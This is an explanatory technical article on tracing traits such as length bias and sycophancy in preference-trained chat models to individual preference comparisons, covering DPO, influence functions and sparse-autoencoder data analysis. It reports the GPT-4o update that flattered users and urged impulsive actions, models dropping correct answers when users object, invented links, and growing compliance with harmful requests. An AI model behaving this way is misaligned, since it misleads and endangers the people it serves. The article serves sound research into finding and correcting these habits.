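# Tracing length bias, sycophancy and other model traits to individual preference comparisons

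## Preference comparisons, the losses trained on them, and what tracing a trait means

A preference comparison consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one recorded as chosen and the other as rejected. Developers train chat assistants on many thousands of these comparisons, normally after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The comparisons make assistants more helpful, but models also pick up unintended habits from them, such as padding an answer or agreeing with a user who is wrong. Tracing a trait means finding the individual comparisons responsible for such a habit, so that someone can remove or correct them and see whether the habit fades.

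Tracing a trait is a kind of debugging, but it is difficult because nobody writes "be longer" into the data. The interpretability company Goodfire, in remarks published by the research institute Ai2 (2026), described a preference dataset as effectively "programming" the model through instructions that no one can simply read.

The label on a pair can come from several places. For HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website. Some datasets are labeled without judging individual pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes 125,000 such pairs that Ai2's open model OLMo 3 learned partly from. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a far smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B,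 wrote every rejected response, so the label records only which model wrote the text.

### How comparisons enter training

The older route goes through a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The margin of the pair is the difference between their scores:

$$m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)$$

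The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns this margin into a probability that a judge picks $y^+$. That probability is $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, the logistic function, which equals one half when the two scores are level and approaches 1 as the chosen response pulls ahead. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average, over all pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

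When the chosen and rejected responses have equal scores, a pair's loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher, and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The current margin $m$ also affects how strongly training on the pair changes that margin. The strength is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2. A pair's effect therefore depends on what the model has already learned from the other pairs, which is one reason attribution takes more than counting labels.

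The loss does not depend on *why* a response won. If the chosen response is both more accurate and longer, rewarding accuracy and rewarding length both reduce the loss. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) expresses the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that separates chosen from rejected responses, assuming the concepts are statistically independent. Some of these concepts correlate with the labels even though no one intended to reward them.

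A reward model does not talk to users. A further stage, reinforcement learning, turns its scores into behavior: the language model, which this literature calls the policy and writes $\pi$, generates responses, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The usual objective to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model (usually the SFT checkpoint), and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

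Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

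$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response $y$. The loss is again $-\log \sigma(m)$, with each score replaced by $\beta$ times the logarithm of a probability ratio. If training starts from the reference model, every ratio is initially 1 and every margin is initially zero.

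Much experimental work in this field trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The original weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices whose product $BA$ is added to it, giving $W_0 + BA$. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Reductions of that size make it more practical to train a model repeatedly on altered data.

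### Length bias and sycophancy

Length bias is a preference for longer text even when the extra length doesn't make it better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two responses to a question about the benefits of exercise. One names three benefits in ten words, and the other describes the same three at greater length, with references to "cardiovascular system functionality" and cortisol.

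Longer answers are often better, though, so a usable definition has to hold quality fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with grade-school math problems. Each problem had a correct solution averaging about 170 words, a wrong one averaging about 180, and a correct one padded to nearly 480. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct solution over the wrong one equally often, padded or not. None of the five reward models they tested did. An older model favored padding, while several newer ones, trained on data curated against verbosity, penalized it so much that a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one.

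Work linking length bias to preference data goes back to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which counted how often the longer response was chosen in three datasets: 55.7% of the time in WebGPT (answers to open questions), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogues). These skews are mild, yet the scores of reward models trained on the data correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively, and reinforcement learning on the WebGPT reward model raised the average answer length from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. The dataset with the mildest skew produced the strongest correlation, so a count of labels is a poor guide to what a model will learn from them. The same caution applies to a more recent count in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which reports that the shorter response was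 chosen in 40.3% of a large pool of human-labeled pairs and adds that one cannot tell from this figure whether length caused the preferences.

Sycophancy is harder to define because the word covers flattery as well as agreement, and agreement is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, meaning that the model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Under this definition, agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy.

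The first evidence of sycophancy in preference data also came in 2023, from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 HH-RLHF pairs in terms of 23 features, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the human choice from those features. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

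Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found that the preference for agreeable responses varies between datasets. They computed how often the chosen response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, and got 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right, but there was also a gap of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena on moral or interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether human feedback favors sycophancy seems to depend a good deal on who gives it and what they were asked to judge.

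### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day.

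The update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Offline evaluations and tests with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy.

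The thumbs ratings were not strictly comparison data, since each one judges a single response. The episode still illustrates the problem well, because OpenAI's explanation covers only whole reward signals and their relative weight. It does not identify which ratings mattered or show that any small set of them did.

### The causal question

Attribution tries to go down to the single example. Let $D$ be the full set of comparisons, and let $T(D)$ be a number that measures the trait in a model trained on $D$ from a fixed starting checkpoint. For pair $i$ the leave-one-out effect is

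$$\Delta_i = T(D) - T(D \setminus \{i\})$$

This is the trait's level after training with the pair minus its level after training without it. A positive value means that the pair strengthens the trait. A related measure instead compares against training with the pair's chosen and rejected responses swapped. The two measures can differ because removing the pair only eliminates its influence, while swapping the responses also adds influence in the opposite direction.

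Nobody computes $\Delta_i$ directly for a whole dataset, because that would take one further training run per pair, or 260,000 runs for OLMo 3's DPO stage. Most methods estimate it instead, for example with influence functions. Even exact values of $\Delta_i$ don't show the effect of a group of pairs, which has to be studied separately. If a thousand near-identical pairs all push toward longer answers, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, so each will have a leave-one-out effect close to zero even though the thousand together produce the trait.

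Blank and colleagues tested the effect of relabeling an entire group of comparisons at once. They measured sycophancy as how often a model abandons a correct answer to a factual question when the user objects. OLMo-3-7B did this 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. DPO on the pairs written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B raised the rate to 35%. When they reversed the labels but left the text unchanged, the rate after DPO was 0.6%.

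### Displaying a trait, being mislabeled, and causing a trait

That experiment also shows that preference data can cause sycophancy without displaying it. Only 4% of OLMo 3's preference data consists of multi-turn conversations. A text search found just 11 in which the user makes a factual correction, and the assistant doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of them.

A pair *displays* a trait when the trait is visible in its text, typically more in the chosen response than in the rejected one. A pair is *mislabeled* when the intended judge, on reflection, would have made a different choice from the one recorded. A pair *causes* a trait when the trained model would show less of it if the pair had been absent or reversed. These properties sometimes, but not always, occur together. Suppose a user says that 21 is a prime number, and the chosen response agrees while the rejected one points out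 that 3 × 7 = 21. That pair displays sycophancy and is mislabeled, and it may also cause some sycophancy in the trained model.

If the number were 17, the chosen response would still agree with the user, but the label would be correct. A filter that deletes agreeable answers would remove this pair along with the mislabeled one, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues count many pairs like it. Such a pair could conceivably still contribute to sycophancy. The same researchers note that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for the right reason and still leave the model with a broader association between agreement and reward. A pair can also be mislabeled without bearing on sycophancy, as when an annotator picks the wrong boiling point for ethanol and the user had expressed no view.

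The Qwen pairs are the hardest case for any search based on errors. The larger model's answer is usually the better one, so most of the labels are presumably right, and looking for errors would not find the source of the trait. The chosen responses alone do not account for the trait either, since ordinary fine-tuning on them, without the rejected responses, produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues conclude that the trained model learns from the relative difference between the two models that wrote the responses.

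In other cases, the pairs that display a trait also help cause it. Preference training made OLMo more willing to comply with harmful requests, and Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs whose chosen response encouraged compliance and whose rejected response discouraged it. This finding is specific to those pairs, and reading them could only have suggested it.

### Traits of the reward model and traits of the assistant

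Attribution on a reward model can estimate which comparisons raised the score of a flattering response, but not whether the assistant will flatter users. That also depends on the reinforcement learning that follows, including the starting model, the prompts, the value of $\beta$ and any other reward signals. If OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o case is right, the balance between reward signals was a large part of the problem, and even perfect attribution within one reward model would not have revealed it.

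Sharma and colleagues showed how loose the connection can be. They studied the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. But when they used it to pick the best-scoring of up to 32 sampled responses, the assistant repeated a user's mistaken attribution of a poem less often. That same kind of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have supplied some of it.

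Correcting a reward can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores and trained a small Llama model on the result. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. Scoring a fixed set of test responses would not have revealed this, because the trained policy writes different responses.

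DPO has no such gap, because the comparisons train the assistant itself. $T$ can therefore measure the behavior that users will see, and retraining on edited data tests the claim directly. A developer may still add later training stages, as Ai2 did with OLMo 3, where reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers followed DPO. The full DPO stage raised sycophancy in OLMo-3-7B from 12% to 32%, and Blank and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly level through the reinforcement learning.

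## Choosing the trait and a number that measures it

Computing the leave-one-out effect requires first choosing $T$, the number that measures the trait. A complaint such as "it flatters" could refer to several habits. The model might praise users' questions, endorse their opinions, or drop a correct answer when they object, and a test for one of these habits can easily miss the others.

The attribution method also limits the choice of number. Counterfactual retraining works with any number that can be computed from a finished model. Influence functions need the number's gradient, which is the rate at which it changes as each parameter of the model changes, so the number has to vary smoothly with the parameters. That still leaves many options. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, note that influence functions extend to any single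 quantity of interest, such as a loss on test data or one prediction.

### Four kinds of target

Let $y^{\text{trait}}$ be a response that shows the trait and $y^{\text{plain}}$ a response to the same prompt that doesn't. The score $r$ is the reward model's output or, in DPO, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference model's. Each number in the table rises as the trait gets stronger.

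| Target | What one computes, averaged over test prompts | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on test pairs whose chosen response lacks the trait | $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{\text{plain}}) - r(x,y^{\text{trait}})\big)$ | Yes |
| Margin on matched responses | $r(x,y^{\text{trait}}) - r(x,y^{\text{plain}})$ | Yes |
| Log-probability difference | $\log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{trait}} \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^{\text{plain}} \mid x)$ | Yes |
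| Judged frequency | Share of sampled answers in which a judge finds the trait | No |

The test loss is the easiest to set up, because it needs only ordinary comparisons in which the chosen response lacks the trait. Min and colleagues recommend a test set that favors concise responses for finding length-biased training pairs. They used one in their experiments, along with a smaller set for sycophancy. However, the gradient of the test loss weights each test pair by the same factor $\sigma(-m)$ as in the training loss, so the target mostly reflects the pairs on which the model already favors the trait, and a few mislabeled ones can distort it.

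The margin on matched responses gives every test pair the same weight, but it needs purpose-made pairs. Its size also means little by itself, because doubling all of a reward model's scores would double the margin without changing which response wins. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often the trait-showing response won, and for comparison they collected human votes on 100 matched pairs per trait. The models they tested preferred list formatting 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so the win rate alone would overstate the bias. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vague or jargon-heavy responses. A count of wins can show how serious the problem is, but it has no gradient, so attribution has to use the margin.

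For a model trained with DPO, the margin and the log-probability difference are nearly the same thing:

$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\text{trait}} \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^{\text{plain}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\text{trait}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\text{plain}} \mid x)}\right]$$

The reference term stays fixed during training, so the gradients of the margin and the log-probability difference differ only by the factor $\beta$, and an influence method will rank the training pairs identically for either target. But when training starts from the reference model, the margin starts at zero whatever that model's habits are, while the log-probability difference shows which response that model already made more likely.

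Both numbers can be misleading when the trait is length. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If training adds 0.1 to the log-probability of every token, a 230-token answer gains 23 and a 100-token answer gains 10. The difference between them rises by 13, even though the model may be no more likely to write long answers. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens removes this effect.

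Judged frequency comes closest to what users encounter. The model answers a set of prompts, and a judge, often another language model, counts the answers that show the trait. Blank and colleagues measured how often OLMo's sampled answers were sycophantic. Some traits don't need a judge. Bhalla and colleagues used string search to detect bold text and emojis and counted hyperlinks, but for flattery they had GPT-5.5 grade the answers from 1 to 7.

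The judged frequency of a trait can't be differentiated directly, because small changes to the parameters alter the probability of each answer but not the answers already sampled or the judge's verdicts on them. One can estimate a gradient by weighting each answer's log-probability by its verdict, as reinforcement learning does, but the estimate will be noisy if the trait is rare. A practical alternative is to report the judged frequency before and after retraining, and to use a differentiable target, such as the margin on test pairs, for attribution. Computing both for the SFT checkpoint and the final model first shows whether they agree. If DPO raised the judged frequency but didn't move the margin, the test pairs are measuring something other than the trait, and attribution based on them will have the same problem.

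### Matched test pairs

For length, a matched pair might answer the question "How many days are there in a leap year?" The short response is "A leap year has 366 days." The long one is "A leap year is a year that has 366 days in it, so if the year in question is a leap year, the number of days it contains will be 366." Both give the same fact in the same neutral tone, so a reward model that scores the long one higher is presumably responding to its length.

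Sycophancy takes more work. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Can you?" The responses "Yes, you can" and "No, you can't" have the same length, but one is false. A model might prefer it out of deference or because it has learned the myth, and these would have different sources in the data. A second prompt separates them. Let $x_1$ be the prompt above and $x_2$ the same prompt from a user who is sure that you *can't* see the wall. The target is then

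$$\big[r(x_1,\text{yes}) - r(x_1,\text{no})\big] - \big[r(x_2,\text{yes}) - r(x_2,\text{no})\big]$$

If the model has only learned the myth as fact, its preference for "yes" is the same under both prompts and the target is zero. The target is positive if that preference shifts toward the user's view.

Published examples often mix several traits. To illustrate sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues pair a nine-word statement about the benefits of exercise with a gushing 24-word reply that calls the user's question "insightful". A reward model with only length bias would also prefer the gushing reply. Their long answer about exercise also contains technical vocabulary, which they treat elsewhere as a separate trait, and adds advice about exercising for 30 minutes a day. The gushing reply also illustrates only praise, and a model could avoid praise and still agree with everything the user believes.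 For their sycophancy measurements, they instead generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

### How length and quality get mixed up

Suppose that a reward model's score is roughly $aq + b\ell$, where $q$ is the quality of a response, $\ell$ is its length, and training determines $a$ and $b$. The margin of a longer response over a shorter one is

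$$a\,(q_{\text{long}} - q_{\text{short}}) + b\,(\ell_{\text{long}} - \ell_{\text{short}})$$

Length bias is the coefficient $b$. Longer answers are often better, so in a test set of ordinary responses the quality difference is positive, and any training pair that teaches the model to give more weight to quality will increase the target. Attribution would then list good comparisons among the causes of length bias, and deleting them would make the model worse. With a test loss, the opposite can happen. If the concise responses in the test set are also more accurate, a training pair that teaches the model to give less weight to accuracy raises the loss and looks like a source of length bias. When the two responses in a test pair are equally good, the term containing $a$ is zero and only $b$ remains.

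The same problem affects attempts to measure a reward model's biases. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of comparing a reward model's average scores for positive and negative texts. If the negative texts contain more typos, the comparison could show a large effect of sentiment even when sentiment doesn't affect the scores. To avoid this, a language model can be told to rewrite each response and change only the trait, but rewriters make other changes too. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when rewriting.

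RATE gets around this by rewriting twice. Take a long answer $y$. A language model shortens it to $y'$, then lengthens $y'$ again to get $y''$, and the estimate of the effect is

$$r(x,y'') - r(x,y')$$

The comparison excludes the original answer and uses only two texts that the rewriter has polished, so the effect of the polish cancels on average. To show that the polish would otherwise matter, Reber and colleagues rewrote HH-RLHF responses to the opposite sentiment and back. The rewards did not return to their original distribution, which they would have done if only sentiment had changed.

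The rewriter's side effects cancel only if they are similar in both directions and add to the score without interacting with the trait. Length is a hard case because lengthening an answer can introduce new facts or mistakes, while shortening it can only drop them. RATE, which Bharadwaj and colleagues used to build their test pairs, seems a sensible default, but someone still has to read a sample of the results.

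### Looking for traits nobody has named

Matched pairs are useful only once someone has thought of the trait, and OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update did not cover sycophancy. An alternative is to describe how the chosen responses in the dataset differ from the rejected ones, and treat each consistent difference as something the model may learn.

Recent work does this with sparse autoencoders. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers, which rarely mean much individually. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate this vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock:

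$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \quad \text{with most } z_j = 0$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $z_j$ is its activation on that token. Many features are active on text with something recognizable in common, such as refusals or discussions of scripture, though nobody specifies these concepts in advance. A language model generates a label for a feature from passages where that feature is active, and the label can be wrong.

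Bhalla and colleagues trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 features on Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning. The main text gives the layer as 24, but the appendix gives it as 20. The autoencoder accounted for 83% of the variance in the model's activations on Dolci, the preference dataset from OLMo 3's DPO stage, so it missed some of what the layer represents. Their feature-conditioned analysis covered 259,842 Dolci pairs.

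1. For each response, record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Group the features. One concept often spreads over many narrow features, so the researchers combined those that tend to be active on the same texts, which gave 814 feature clusters.
3. Group the pairs by subject. For each pair, add up the feature activity in both responses, ignoring which one won, and cluster the pairs on the result. After setting aside 12,993 pairs with very little activity, they had 512 groups with a median size of 401.
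4. Score each pair on each feature cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the chosen response's tokens but not of the rejected one's, as −1 in the reverse case, and as 0 otherwise. The average over the cluster's features lies between −1 and 1.
5. Compare inside with outside. For each group of pairs and each feature cluster, subtract the average score in all other groups from the average score in this one. Call the difference $\Delta$.
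6. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, and keep only the results that have the same sign in both.

Ignoring the labels in step 3 prevents circularity. If the researchers had grouped pairs by their chosen-minus-rejected differences, finding such a difference within a group would only have reflected how the pairs were grouped.

The comparison in step 5 accounts for length. If chosen responses are usually longer, most features have more chances to appear in them, and scores will be positive nearly everywhere. Suppose a feature cluster for praise averages 0.30 among questions about physics and 0.05 in the rest of the dataset. Then $\Delta$ is 0.25, the excess specific to physics. But a preference that is equally strong in every group gets a $\Delta$ of zero, so an evenly spread trait, which length bias could well be, won't appear in the ranking. Finding such a trait requires inspecting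 the dataset-wide averages as well.

The split-half check is lenient, because pure noise would produce matching signs half the time and the check covers about 417,000 combinations of a group and a feature cluster. The ranking filters out more, because by default it uses the smaller of the two half-sample effects. Pairs that share a template or source can also land in both halves and make an effect look more reliable than it is. Goodfire warns in its public viewer for the dataset that the $z$ scores shown there are inflated, and recommends using them only for ranking.

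A second analysis, which Bhalla and colleagues call prompt-conditioned, finds groups of features that are active on the same prompts. For each group, it selects the pairs whose prompts show the group most strongly and compares their chosen-minus-rejected differences with those in the other pairs. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

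### Predictions and findings on Dolci

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO. They sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much the activity of each feature cluster changed. The feature-conditioned predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes across clusters ($R^2$ = 0.9), compared with 58% for the prompt-conditioned predictions ($R^2$ = 0.58). The researchers attribute the lower value to the small size of many prompt clusters, which often contained around 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs.

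An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast that requires no preference training, but some agreement was expected because DPO explicitly makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The prompts also came from the training set, and the prediction and measurement used the same features. Evidence from new prompts is therefore more informative. The analysis had indicated that Dolci rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and DPO did make the model less robust on HarmBench, a public test of responses to harmful requests.

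Goodfire also tried the method on a planted trait. According to its *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary for general readers, the team altered some of the data so that responses mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, even in unrelated contexts, and the pipeline found the cause. An unusual, recurring word is about the easiest trait one could plant, so this result is weak evidence of how well the method works on subtler traits.

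Few people would have thought to test for several of the behaviors found in the unaltered data. In many of the pairs that rewarded unsafe compliance, the excuse was a fictional setting, such as a world where "all real-world ethics are thrown out the window". In another cluster, prompts asked for resources on sensitive topics, and after DPO the model supplied many more links, almost all invented. A third cluster contained requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen responses contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, and Goodfire reports that the trained model complied enthusiastically with such requests.

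The flattery finding is the most relevant to choosing a target. Goodfire had expected DPO to increase sycophancy in general, but the SFT model already scored high on a suite of standard sycophancy tests, and DPO changed the scores only slightly. The prompt-conditioned analysis pointed to speculative physics. After DPO, the model praised users' pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics ideas, which it had previously answered in a neutral, factual way. Bhalla and colleagues found little clearly sycophantic data outside this cluster, even with a classifier built to find it.

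This seems to conflict with Blank and colleagues' result that OLMo 3's DPO stage, which uses the same dataset, nearly tripled sycophancy. The starting models differ, which may explain part of the gap, but Blank and colleagues also measured sycophancy differently, by counting correct answers the model abandoned rather than praise. Whether Dolci teaches sycophancy therefore depends on the measure, and an attribution that starts from the physics questions will probably produce a different list of pairs from one that starts from abandoned answers.

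### Features that predict the labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) published a method similar to Goodfire's some months earlier, in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They wanted to explain why people choose the responses they do, without choosing attributes to examine in advance. They represented each response as a text embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from the whole text, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings in a pair. They used only 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active on a typical pair.

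Movva and colleagues distinguish what a dataset *can* measure from what its labels express. If both responses to every prompt are equally formal, no labels could reveal a preference about formality. For the features that do vary, they fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $\beta_j$ is its estimated effect (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO), and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Including the word count helps avoid mistaking features that only correlate with length for separate preferences. Across seven datasets, the features together captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the labels.

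The estimated preferences often conflict. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, while in HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowers it by 14 points. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points. Most of that dataset's annotators describe themselves as center or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. A reward model might still learn to penalize it on every prompt.

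The approach suits people who are choosing or cleaning a dataset, because it doesn't depend on which model they will train. For the same reason, it can't account for how a particular model represents the text. It would probably also miss factual sycophancy, the habit of endorsing users' factual mistakes. Text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, and Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data.

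### From clusters to individual pairs

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features correlate with annotators' choices but may not cause them, and add that a model can learn a feature either way. Individual pairs also call for caution, because a group's average score can hide pairs that score the opposite way. If 240 pairs in a group of 400 have a score of +1 for some feature cluster and 160 have a score of −1, the average is 0.2. That could well make the group stand out, but deleting the whole group would also remove the 160 pairs with the opposite score.

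A pair may display the trait strongly but have little effect on the trained model, and pairs outside the group can contribute too. After Bhalla and colleagues used a text search to filter out the fan-fiction examples, DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write fan fiction. A correlation across clusters, even one with an $R^2$ of 0.9, supports only the claim that the model changed in the direction the labels favored. This is weaker than Goodfire's description of its method as tracing behaviors back to the data responsible for them.

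The clusters are most useful for choosing which trait to measure. Someone who has found the physics cluster can write new speculative physics questions and give each one a praising response and a neutral response of equal length and accuracy. The margin between the two responses is the number to explain. They can then score every comparison in the dataset, including those that never mention physics, for its contribution to that margin.

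## Influence scores for reward-model and direct preference losses

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how much a trait would change if one comparison were removed from the training data. It uses a derivative, the rate at which the trait would change if that comparison counted slightly more in the training loss. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s to find which observations a fitted model depends on most, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

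### Upweighting one comparison

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss of pair $i$ at parameters $\theta$, and let $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $n$ pairs. Training ends at the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize $R$, so the gradient $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero. The trait $T(\theta)$ is a function of the parameters. The derivation follows Koh and Liang.

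1. Add $\varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$ to the training loss, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The minimum moves from $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta + \delta$, and the gradient of the new loss is zero there: $\nabla R(\hat\theta+\delta) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta+\delta) = 0$.
2. Because $\delta$ is small, $\nabla R(\hat\theta+\delta)$ is approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. The gradient of $\ell_i$ also changes a little, but that change is multiplied by $\varepsilon$ and is negligible. What remains is $H\delta + \varepsilon\nabla\ell_i = 0$.
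3. Solve for the shift in the parameters: $\delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$.
4. The trait changes by $\nabla T^\top \delta$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence score:

$$I_i = -\nabla T^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Each pair starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing it means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. This changes the trait by about $-I_i/n$. The leave-one-out effect $\Delta_i$ has the opposite sign, so it is about $I_i/n$.

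The example gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ points in the direction that raises the pair's loss. Training moves the parameters the other way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The target gradient $\nabla T$ measures how strongly the trait responds to each parameter. The inverse Hessian, between the two gradients, converts the example gradient into the resulting change in the parameters. If many other pairs would fit worse after a move in some direction, the loss curves steeply in that direction and the parameters barely shift. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

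The inverse Hessian matters even for a simple model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When influence scores were computed without it, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help the model classify that image, even though many of them made the prediction worse.

A positive $I_i$ means that giving the pair more weight strengthens the trait. Published scores don't all follow this sign convention. Koh and Liang, and Min and colleagues, compute the change in test loss as a pair gains weight, so a positive score means that the pair raises the test loss. If the chosen responses in the test set lack the trait, a higher test loss means a stronger trait, and these scores have the same sign as $I_i$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, give positive scores to pairs that lower the validation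 loss, so their signs need reversing.

### The two preference losses

For a reward model, the loss of a pair is $-\log\sigma(m_i)$, where $m_i$ is its margin. Let $p_i = \sigma(m_i)$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla \ell_i = -(1-p_i)\,\nabla m_i$$

and the two minus signs cancel in the score:

$$I_i = (1-p_i)\;\nabla T^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla m_i$$

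A pair thus strengthens the trait if the parameter changes that raise its own margin also raise $T$, after accounting for how the other pairs constrain those changes. The weight $1-p_i$ measures how far the model is from fitting the label.

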